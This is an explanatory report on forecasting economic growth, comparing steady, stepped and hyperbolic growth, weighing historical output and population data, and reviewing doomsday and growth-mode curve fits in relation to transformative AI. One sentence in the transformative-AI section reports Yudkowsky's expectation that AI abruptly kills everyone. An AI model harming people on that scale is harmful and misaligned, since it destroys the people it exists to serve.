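# Extrapolating economic growth: steady growth, accelerating growth and the time horizons of decisions

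## What growth rates mean over five, ten and thirty years

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Extrapolating growth means projecting the pattern of past years forward. Pension funds, finance ministries and climate modellers all do this because they need to estimate how large the economy will be when a pension falls due or a power station opens. The usual guess for the world economy is about 3 percent a year, which is roughly the average since 1900 according to Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Over thousands of years, however, the growth rate has risen, and some economists and AI researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could raise it again, perhaps tenfold.

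This possibility matters more the longer a plan runs. An error in the growth forecast that is manageable in a five-year budget would ruin a thirty-year one. The arithmetic behind this difference is short enough to do by hand.

### What economists measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the total for all countries. Statisticians remove inflation before computing growth, so that a rise means more output rather than higher prices. When they add countries together, they usually also adjust for price differences between countries, since the same haircut costs less in Delhi than in Zurich. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) puts GWP in 2019 at $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative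 AI"*, point out that GDP misses free digital goods and quality improvements in personalised services, and AI is likely to produce plenty of both.

Output per person, which is total output divided by population, is a better guide to living standards than total output. Total output grows at roughly the growth rate of output per person plus that of the population, so if output per person grows by 2 percent and population by 1 percent, total output grows by about 3 percent. The frontier economy is the country or group of countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person, today usually the United States. Output per person there has grown at a remarkably steady rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts that rate at about 2 percent a year since 1900. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in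 the growth rate*, gives 1.7 percent for the United States since 1820.

A poorer country can grow faster than the frontier for a while by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. This catch-up growth fades as the gap closes, as it did in Japan. World growth comes from growth at the frontier, catch-up growth and population growth, so GWP can grow by 3 percent a year while output per person at the frontier grows by 2 percent.

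The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected in April 2026 that world growth would settle a little above 3 percent in the medium term, compared with an average of 3.7 percent in 2000–19. Growth varies widely between economies. The fund's October forecasts for 2026, which ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), were 1.1 percent for the euro area, 2.3 percent for the United States, 4.5 percent for China and 7 percent for India, while it expected the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia to shrink.

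### From growth rates to sizes

An economy that grows by 3 percent a year is 1.03 times as large after one year and 1.03 × 1.03 times as large after two. After thirty years it is 1.03³⁰, or about 2.4, times as large. Each year's growth builds on the growth of the years before it, as with compound interest.

The doubling time is the number of years an economy needs to double at its current growth rate. For a growth rate g, written as a fraction, it is the n that satisfies (1 + g)^n = 2, which gives n = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation. At 7 percent a year, India's economy doubles in about ten years, while the euro area's at 1.1 percent would need more than sixty. The formula can also be used to find the growth rate from a known doubling time. World output doubled in the nineteen years from 2000 to 2019, which implies growth of about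 3.7 percent a year, the same as the IMF's average for the period.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 5 years | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.16 | 1.34 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 3.7 | 13.8 | 2,600 |

*Sizes are multiples of the starting economy.*

If someone expects 3 percent growth and gets 2, the economy is about 5 percent smaller than expected after five years and a quarter smaller after thirty. At 30 percent a year, the rate in the bottom row, the economy doubles more than eleven times in thirty years and ends up about 2,600 times larger. That figure is only arithmetic, since no economy has ever grown so fast for so long, but it explains why people who take 30 percent growth seriously find it hard to discuss the 2050s in ordinary terms.

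### Steady growth, a step up, and continuous acceleration

Under steady (exponential) growth, output rises by the same percentage each year, so it always takes the same time to double. On a graph whose vertical axis gives equal space to each doubling, this growth appears as a straight line. US output per person has grown in roughly this way since 1870.

Growth can also step up from one steady rate to another. The line on the graph is then straight, bends once and continues straight at a steeper angle. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one such scenario, based on the forecasts of the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Growth starts near 2 percent a year, reaches 15 percent in 2027 and stays at 30 percent from 2028 onwards. The doubling time drops from about 34 years to under three and then stops falling. This pattern is hard to forecast because output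 before the step can look exactly like output in an economy where no step is coming. If growth runs at 3 percent for ten years and then at 30 percent for twenty, the economy ends up about 255 times its original size, but the first ten years of figures show only steady 3 percent growth.

In continuous acceleration, or super-exponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the line on the graph curves upwards throughout.

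A small change in assumptions can determine whether an economy makes a step to a new constant growth rate or goes through an acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which machines can do all the work, including building more machines. If each machine can build a fixed number of new ones per year, the stock of machines grows at a constant rate, perhaps a very high one. But if technical progress keeps raising the number each machine can build, the growth rate keeps rising too, and the stock might double in the first year and triple in the second.

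### The equation for hyperbolic growth

The simplest mathematical form of continuous acceleration makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy. Let y be output, t the time in years and s a constant. Steady growth means dy/dt = s·y, so that each year adds a fixed fraction of what is already there. Hyperbolic growth means

growth rate = (dy/dt) / y = s·y^B

or, multiplying through by y,

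dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The exponent B controls how strongly the growth rate depends on the economy's size. With B = 0, growth is steady. With B = 1, the growth rate doubles when the economy doubles in size. With B = 0.5, it rises by a factor of about 1.41, the square root of 2. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from twelve thousand years of world output, is 0.55.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate from the starting point, where output is y₀:

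y₀^(−B) − y^(−B) = s·B·t

Rearranging for y gives

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

For positive B, the expression inside the brackets shrinks steadily as time passes. When it reaches zero, y is zero raised to a negative power, which is infinite. That happens at the time

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

Since the starting growth rate g₀ equals s·y₀^B, the same date takes a much handier form:

t_c = 1 / (B × g₀)

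In the accelerating-growth model, the time until output becomes infinite depends only on today's growth rate and the exponent B. For an economy growing at 3 percent with B = 0.5, that time is 1 / (0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years.

Infinite output is impossible, so the model must break down by the blow-up date, because something that the equation leaves out has begun to matter. The economist Robert Solow once remarked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". Roodman suggests several possible omissions. One is the time that real inventions take to be adopted, since the equation treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps, each of which spreads round the world at once. If the model moves in steps of finite length instead, output becomes enormous but never infinite. The equation also leaves out natural resources.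 When Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to two thousand years of world population and arrived, evidently with tongue in cheek, at a blow-up date of Friday 13 November 2026. The model failed decades before that date, because population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. A blow-up date is therefore poor evidence about what will happen on the date itself, but better evidence that the present pattern cannot continue until then. The pattern could end in a burst of very fast growth, a levelling off or a crash.

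### Two economies that start alike

Two economies start at size 1, both growing at 3 percent a year. The first keeps growing at that rate, while the second follows the hyperbolic equation with B = 0.5. Growth in both compounds continuously rather than once a year, so the steady economy reaches 1.35 after ten years instead of the 1.34 in the earlier table.

With these numbers the steady economy is e^(0.03t), and the general solution for the accelerating one simplifies to

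y = 1 / (1 − 0.015t)²

After ten years the bracket is 0.85, its square is 0.7225, and output is 1 / 0.7225, or 1.38. After forty years the bracket is 0.4 and output is 1 / 0.16, or about 6.3.

| Year | Steady economy | Accelerating economy | Growth rate of the accelerating economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.04 | 4.3% |
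| 30 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.5% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 7.5% |
| 60 | 6.0 | 100 | 30% |
| 67 | 7.4 | no finite value | no finite value |

The second economy can reach infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. The first takes 19.5 years, the next 13.8, then 9.8, then 6.9. The infinite series of intervals adds up to 66.7 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the blow-up date.

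After ten years the accelerating economy is 2.5 percent larger than the steady one, a difference of less than one year's growth. Its growth has averaged about 3.25 percent a year instead of 3. An analyst with ten years of data could hardly tell the two apart, because growth varies by more than this for reasons unrelated to long-run acceleration. World growth was 3.5 percent in 2025, and the IMF expects 3.1 percent for 2026, partly because of war and high oil prices. Long-run averages vary too. The gap between the 3.7 percent average of 2000–19 and the IMF's medium-term projection is about half a point, twice the gap in the example.

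For a ten-year plan made at the start, the choice between the two curves barely matters. At thirty years the accelerating economy is a third larger than the steady one, and at sixty it is more than sixteen times as large. The choice matters much more for a ten-year plan made later. By year 50 the accelerating economy is growing at 12 percent a year. A planner who assumed that rate would continue would expect the economy to grow 3.3-fold over the next ten years, but it would grow more than sixfold.

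### Explosive growth and transformative AI

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate. At that rate, the world economy would double in under three years. The threshold is a round number chosen to be far outside past experience, and nothing special happens to an economy when it crosses it.

Transformative AI is a looser term for AI with an effect on the economy at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses it in roughly that sense. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that drives world growth to about 20 to 30 percent a year. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2025 paper by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets a much lower bar. According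 to Wladawsky-Berger's summary (2025), the paper requires total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average. If that average is around 1 percent a year, the threshold would be 3 to 5 percent a year.

Other definitions describe what the AI can do instead of specifying a growth rate. Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reserves the term for AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the term more broadly in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They distinguish three levels and compare the one they call simply "transformative AI" to electricity and the internal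 combustion engine, neither of which raised growth to anywhere near 20 percent.

Two people who give different odds of transformative AI by 2050 may therefore disagree mainly about what "transformative" means. But AI could also in fact become extremely capable without ever causing explosive growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose main expectation is that growth stays at about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly kills everyone.

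The exact threshold matters more if growth levels off than if it keeps accelerating. The accelerating economy in the example reaches 15 percent a year in about year 53, 20 percent in year 57 and 30 percent in year 60, so the choice among these thresholds changes the date by at most seven years. An economy that steps up to 15 percent and stays there doubles every five years but never meets Davidson's definition or Cotra's.

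## Choosing a historical growth series and judging its reliability

An analyst cannot distinguish steady growth from slow acceleration with only ten years of data, so they need a longer record. They also need to choose which quantity to extrapolate and when to start the series. The usual choices are output per person in the United States since the nineteenth century and gross world product since the beginning of farming, and they lead to very different forecasts.

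Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. The graph Davidson uses starts in 1870, and the only real break in its trend is the Great Depression of the 1930s. Growth has been less steady in England and in Western Europe as a whole. If the trend continues to 2100, world output will grow only slightly faster than 2 percent a year.

World output over ten thousand years shows accelerating growth. Davidson, working from Roodman's series, writes that growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred. Extrapolating this pattern gives 30 percent annual growth within a few decades.

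The population and output figures that Roodman prints match those dates only roughly. They imply these average growth rates:

| Period | Population growth per year | GWP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004% | 0.005% |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 0.034% | 0.035% |
| 4000–1000 BCE | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1100 | 0.19% | 0.31% |
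| 1100–1400 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| 1400–1500 | 0.22% | 0.37% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.16% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.46% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 1.5% | 3.4% |

Growth rose above 0.3 percent in the eleventh century, then fell almost to zero. It rose above that rate again in the fifteenth century, then stayed below it until after 1700. It reached 3 percent only after 1950, half a century later than Davidson's date.

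These differences can shift a forecast by a century. One simple extrapolation assumes that each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes the same fraction of the time that the previous one took. If growth crossed 0.03 percent in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent in 1950, the waits are about 6,400 and 550 years. The next wait would be 47 years, so growth should have reached 30 percent by 1997. But if the middle crossing moves to an earlier medieval bump in the year 1000, when growth first exceeded 0.3 percent, the waits become 6,000 and 950 years, and 30 percent growth arrives around 2100.

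### How the ancient figures are made

Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so Roodman multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. The population figures before 10,000 BCE come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Those from 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and those from 1500 on come mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For income up to 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumed $400 a year in 1990 dollars, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison also supplied income estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for later dates.

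Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, income per person in this series rises 17 percent, from $400 to $467, while population grows 42-fold, so the early GWP curve almost entirely reflects population growth.

Roodman filled the gaps between Maddison's dates by letting income rise in proportion to population (both in logarithms). This rule produces part of the eleventh-century bump. Population grew by 0.19 percent a year, and the other 0.12 points of growth come from a rise in income that nobody measured. Neither the eleventh century nor the fifteenth would have reached the 0.3 percent threshold on population growth alone. Roodman points out that the rule also makes world income fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

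The economist J. Bradford De Long had earlier filled the gaps differently. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998), he took population figures from the economist Michael Kremer and inferred income from the rate of population growth. He relied on the Malthusian idea that where food limits population, better-fed people multiply faster, so faster population growth suggests higher income. According to Roodman's reconstruction, De Long found that between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, and he applied that relationship back a million years. Roodman dropped the method because the relationship came from an era in which the world was leaving Malthusian conditions behind. Over the first millennium CE, income per person rose from $404 to $494 in De Long's estimates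 but fell from $467 to $453 in Maddison's.

De Long also offered a version that multiplies growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four, to account for new and better goods that ordinary statistics miss. Spread over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to modern growth and nothing to earlier growth, which makes the acceleration look steeper. Roodman left the adjustment out because goods also improved before 1800 and nobody can say by how much. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, likewise preferred De Long's series without it.

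### Where the population figures come from

Estimates of early output depend mostly on population figures. Some of these figures have a basis in records, since ancient China and Rome held censuses, according to Open Philanthropy's post on Roodman's work. Most of the world had no such censuses, and modern ones became widespread only in the nineteenth century.

Newberry compared six data sets and judged that all of them rest on educated guesses. Authors usually adjust earlier estimates, which were themselves adjusted from older ones, so a recent table may contain numbers forty to a hundred years old. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use and that Newberry rates highest, gives almost the same estimates as McEvedy and Jones for the period before the twentieth century. McEvedy and Jones relied on work from the 1940s, and their estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE were based partly on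 the population density of gorillas.

Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined closely how McEvedy and Jones produced their population estimates. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for a general audience, and the pair were candid about their methods, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900, and assigned 35 percent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. Often they started from the kind of economy they believed a place had and worked out how many people it could feed. Economists who use these estimates as a sign of economic progress are therefore partly measuring McEvedy and Jones's opinions about those economies.

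Their world total for 1 CE has a more serious problem. They preferred a low figure because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought described population growth, so using it to test whether growth was exponential is circular.

Kremer (1993) used the same atlas in an influential paper arguing that population growth had risen with population. Kremer acknowledged measurement error but had little doubt that growth had sped up over human history. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel went back to the sources for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman's population numbers for those millennia come from the same atlas, so the finding also affects the newer series. Those millennia include the whole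 period in which growth supposedly first passed 0.03 percent. The figures look like a rule of thumb, roughly doubling every thousand years from 7 million people in 4000 BCE to 14, 27 and then 50 million.

De Long remarked that choosing a different authority would have made no difference, because the long-run estimates are so close together. But the estimators copied so much from one another that their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. De Long also noted an exception, an estimate for around 5000 BCE that was about eight times as high as the others.

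### What one error does to the growth rate

Growth rates in antiquity were so low that a modest mistake in one population figure can swamp them. If the true population at the start of a period was k times the accepted figure, the average growth rate over the next T years falls by

ln(k) / T

With k = 1.5 and T = 1,500 years, this is 0.405 / 1,500, or about 0.027 percentage points a year. That sounds tiny. But in Roodman's figures population grew by only 0.064 percent a year between 1 and 1500, so the correction removes more than two-fifths of the growth. Raising the population of 1 CE also raises the growth that came before it:

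| Population in 1 CE | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth per year, 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 112 million (too high by a factor of 1.5) | 0.033% | 0.091% |
| 168 million (Roodman's figure) | 0.037% | 0.064% |
| 252 million (too low by a factor of 1.5) | 0.041% | 0.037% |

*The brackets describe the error in Roodman's figure if the population in that row is the true one.*

In the middle row, growth nearly doubles after 1 CE. In the bottom row it slows slightly, and the acceleration has gone.

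An error of this size is quite possible. The U.S. Census Bureau lists published estimates of world population in 1 CE that range from 170 million to 400 million. McEvedy and Jones's is the lowest, and the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben's, at 255 million, is 1.5 times as high. HYDE's stated uncertainty is plus or minus 75 percent for 1 CE and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Roodman therefore gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones.

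Estimates for recent centuries are much more reliable. HYDE's margin of error for 1900 is 5 percent. An error of that size would change the estimate of average population growth over the twentieth century, which is about 1.4 percent a year, by 0.05 percentage points.

### Archaeological evidence and Christiano's reply

Garfinkel also examined several archaeological data sets that economists had apparently not analysed before. Many are based on radiocarbon dating. Researchers count the dated remains from each period in a region and treat the count as a rough guide to the region's population at the time. An advantage of these data is that they come from physical remains rather than older books.

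One such study, *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that populations worldwide grew by about 0.04 percent a year during most of the last 12,000 years, close to the average in Roodman's series before 1 CE. But it also found that societies taking up farming grew at the same rate as contemporary foragers, which conflicts with the usual account. Newberry interprets HYDE as showing that foragers had no sustained growth and farmers typically grew by 0.1 percent a year, and cites a genetic study that found population growth rose fivefold with farming.

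Garfinkel concluded that the best-grounded data sets are at least weakly in tension with a long, continuous acceleration in growth. Garfinkel was certain that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, provisionally accepted the point about 1 CE in a comment on the essay. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have grown 13,000-fold before 1 CE. Nobody believes that, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise before 1 CE, which is far more plausible. An error of 50 percent or less in one number is enough to turn the first result into something close to the second. Christiano therefore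 agreed to discard the comparison, but said that this removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and left the overall case about as strong as before.

Christiano was less impressed by the radiocarbon evidence, and doubted that it could track changes in population growth while people were changing how they lived and what they made. Farmers and foragers leave different things behind. Newberry notes that old deposits also tend to disappear, which would make early populations look too small. Of the series Garfinkel discussed, Christiano expected only the one for China's population to count as evidence on its own, and thought it too was compatible with noisy acceleration.

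Garfinkel partly conceded, putting the chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question at about a third, and said the other data sets were probably close to useless. The two still disagreed about which pattern to assume when the data run out, but neither defended the traditional figures for the years 1 to 1500 as a reliable measure of growth.

### England from 1250 to 1870

England offers much better evidence about a change from stagnation to growth, because long records of wages and population survive. But productivity is hard to infer from wages, which also depend on the supply of workers. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues, including the Black Death, halved the population, and the shortage of workers raised real wages a great deal. As the population recovered over the next century and a half, wages fell again. Wages could have risen and fallen this way even if technology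 had not changed at all.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separated the two effects. Their simplest model has a fixed amount of land Z, a number of workers L and a level of productivity A. The real wage W is then

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α

The exponent α measures how strongly crowding on the land pulls wages down. In logarithms, written in lower case, with a constant φ for the fixed terms, the equation becomes

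w = φ + a − α·l

Productivity can be calculated from wages, population and α. If α were 0.5, for example, halving the number of workers would raise wages by 41 percent with no change in productivity. If wages actually rose by 50 percent, productivity must have risen by about 6 percent.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α in two ways. One compares wages and population before and after the Black Death, which killed people for reasons that had little to do with wages. The other fits a fuller model in which wages also affect how fast the population grows. The two estimates were similar. The method assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output, which Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption for medieval England.

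The central evidence requires no estimation. England had almost exactly the same population and real wages in 1630 as in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, real wages at a given population began to rise.

They estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860, or 0.2 and 0.5 percent a year. Their estimate of the increase after 1810 would have been larger if they had held the role of land constant. Steam power meant that producing energy no longer took up land, so population growth lowered wages less than before. They attribute much of the extra output growth of the Industrial Revolution to this change, not to faster productivity growth.

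Estimates differ even for England. In Gregory Clark's earlier series, productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. Stephen Broadberry and co-authors find slow but steady growth in output per person from 1270 onwards. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of noticeable productivity growth to around 1600. Their estimate for the preceding period is zero, but they cannot exclude very slow growth, because the range they consider credible includes the rate that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200 to 1500.

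The Industrial Revolution began slowly. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses improved British data to show that output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 percent a year in the sixty years after 1770. By 1820, half a century after James Watt patented his steam engine, output per worker was only 15.9 percent higher than in 1770. Total factor productivity growth rose gradually, reaching 0.6 to 0.8 percent a year between 1830 and 1860. An older estimate by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had output per worker growing by 1.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, about one percentage point more than the newer data show. Given an error of that size for nineteenth-century Britain, there is little reason to trust the second decimal place of a growth rate for the whole world in the year 1000.

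### Total output or output per person

Crafts's figures also show that the choice of measure matters. Between 1770 and 1820, British output per worker rose by only 0.3 percent a year, but population growth rose from 0.36 percent a year before 1770 to 1.13 percent. If the workforce kept pace with the population, total output grew by about 1.4 percent a year. Models of the earlier economy suggest that population growth above 0.5 percent a year would have lowered wages. Output per worker therefore leaves out most of Britain's achievement, which was to support far more people without making them poorer.

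The same holds more strongly for antiquity. Better farming then led mainly to more people, so income per person could stay near subsistence for thousands of years while technology improved. Total output is therefore the better measure of progress. Estimates of income per person before 1 CE are also nearly worthless as evidence, because researchers largely assumed the figures.

For the present, output per person is often the better guide. In rich countries higher output no longer leads to more children, so a forecast of world output has to treat population separately. Population growth contributed 1.9 percentage points of the 4.9 percent annual growth between 1950 and 1973, but Roodman cites a United Nations projection in which it slows to 0.7 percent by 2100 even in the high variant. An analyst who extrapolates total output without allowing for this slowdown is assuming more people than demographers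 expect. Davidson prefers total output because he wants to forecast it, but he also says that it gives the strongest argument for explosive growth.

The records since 1950 are the natural starting point for a plan of five or ten years. They are imperfect, partly because the long-run world series from Our World in Data joins World Bank figures from 1990 onwards to Maddison-based growth rates for earlier years, as the World Bank's price-adjusted data go back no further. But the errors are small next to growth of 3 percent. Davidson gives this recent evidence more weight for the near future and shifts weight towards the ten-thousand-year series for distant dates. That is reasonable given the length of the longer record, but it makes the longest forecasts rely most on the worst data.

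Some conclusions hold despite almost any error in those data. The published estimates range from 1 to 10 million people in 10,000 BCE and from 170 to 400 million in 1 CE. Even the lowest estimate for 10,000 BCE and the highest for 1 CE give average growth of only 0.06 percent a year, less than a twentieth of the rate in the twentieth century. Growth has therefore sped up enormously since ancient times. We cannot tell from the figures whether it sped up between 1 CE and 1500, or whether the later rise came gradually or in a single jump.

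The choice of starting date can determine the forecast. A series that begins in 1870 leaves out England's faster growth after 1600 and most of the rise in world growth before the twentieth century, so steady growth is almost the only pattern it could show. A series that begins in 1600 includes one fairly well-documented acceleration. One that begins in 10,000 BCE could show a much older trend, but it relies partly on guesses by McEvedy and Jones.

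## Fitting a curve: steady growth, separate growth eras or continuous acceleration

After choosing a data series, an analyst has to choose a curve to fit to it. A steady-growth curve needs only a starting level and a rate. It fits the last few decades well but the last ten thousand years very badly. Curves that join a few eras, each with its own steady rate, fit the long record much better, as do curves that accelerate continuously. Researchers have used both kinds to predict when the next great change in growth will come, and some of the predicted dates have already passed.

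### Von Foerster's doomsday

The most famous date, 13 November 2026, comes from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*. They reasoned that animals competing for food multiply more slowly as they become crowded, but that a larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate. They fitted a hyperbolic equation to 24 population estimates running up to 1958. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that the best exponent was about 1, which makes the growth rate proportional to the population.

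With an exponent of 1, the solution of the equation is simply

population = C / (years left until the blow-up date)

so population multiplied by the years left should give the same number C at every date. Roodman's population figures allow a check:

| Year | Population (billions) | Years left to 13 November 2026 | Product (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.603 | 326.4 | 197 |
| 1900 | 1.563 | 126.4 | 198 |
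| 1950 | 2.528 | 76.4 | 193 |
| 1960 | 3.042 | 66.4 | 202 |
| 1975 | 4.071 | 51.4 | 209 |
| 1990 | 5.269 | 36.4 | 192 |
| 2000 | 6.077 | 26.4 | 160 |
| 2010 | 6.873 | 16.4 | 113 |

The product stays within about 8 percent of 200 billion from 1700 to 1990, thirty years past the end of von Foerster's data. After that it falls sharply. Willms found that population was still ahead of the original curve around 1994, and the blog post *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the curve to around 2000.

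The growth rate fell below the curve long before the population did. On this hyperbola, growth equals 1 divided by the years left, so in 1975 it should have been 1.9 percent a year and rising. Actual growth averaged 1.7 percent over the next five years and kept falling. It took about twenty years of slower growth for the population to fall visibly below the curve, and in 1987 *Science* still printed an article headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which Umpleby includes in his list of the debate. When the date arrived last month, the world had a little over eight billion people, whereas the curve gave 200 billion for a year earlier.

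### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson fits a curve with separate growth eras in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times in 2000). He treats the world economy as a combination of a few smaller economies, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing part can start too small to notice and still come to make up most of the total.

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output reaching back two million years, most of them De Long's, and tried two ways of combining the parts. The simpler way adds them up. The version Hanson prefers joins an old part x and a new part y by the formula

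output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The exponent a controls how abruptly the new part takes over. With a = 1 the formula is ordinary addition, a larger a makes the change sharper, and an a close to zero stretches it out over a long time. The best fit has three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest part | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | |
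| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144-fold |

The estimated a is 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which was sharp, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which was very gradual. The three-mode curve has an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the three-mode curve has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, so some of the improvement comes from flexibility alone.

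Hanson also refitted the curves using only data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the twentieth century. World output rose 37-fold in De Long's series. The simple sum of four modes forecast a 35-fold rise, while the preferred version forecast only 22-fold because it put the switch to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. On the full data, the two versions had fitted almost equally well, with errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent.

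Although the preferred curve is built from steady eras, it also predicted an acceleration after 2000 that did not come. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11 percent a year. In 2020, when the curve has industry and farming contributing equally, total growth is the average of their two rates, or about 5.5 percent. Hanson's data include De Long's extra allowance for better goods, worth about 0.7 percentage points a year, so the figure comparable with ordinary statistics is just under 5 percent. The world economy actually grew by 3.7 percent a year in 2000–19 and has grown more slowly since.

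### A forecast from two transitions

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would be faster than industry by about as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. Each past speed-up had halved the doubling time between seven and eight times. Halving 6.3 years as many times gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The May 2000 version concluded that the world economy "will likely see" such a change within a century. The later version, quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, has "could see" instead, with a doubling time of two weeks or less.

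The precision is an illusion. The table contains only two speed-ups, of 7.9 and 7.2 halvings. If both came from the same bell curve, the usual 95 percent range for a third is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation and n the number of observations. With n = 2 the multiplier t is 12.7, and the range runs from roughly zero to 15 halvings. The next doubling time could then be anything from seven years to an hour and a half. Hanson added a third observation by treating the growth of animal brains, which doubled in maximum size every 34 million years, as the mode before foraging. That narrows the range to between three and a half days and seven weeks, so nearly all the precision depends on counting brain size as a kind of economic growth.

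The result depends just as much on the choice of curve. The sum of four modes did better in the 1900 test, and with that curve the same reasoning gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Doubling every four years means growing 19 percent a year, which is too slow to count as explosive by Davidson's definition. The start date of the next mode is no more certain. If the economy grows as much during the industrial mode as it did during farming or foraging, the preferred curve puts the start in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075.

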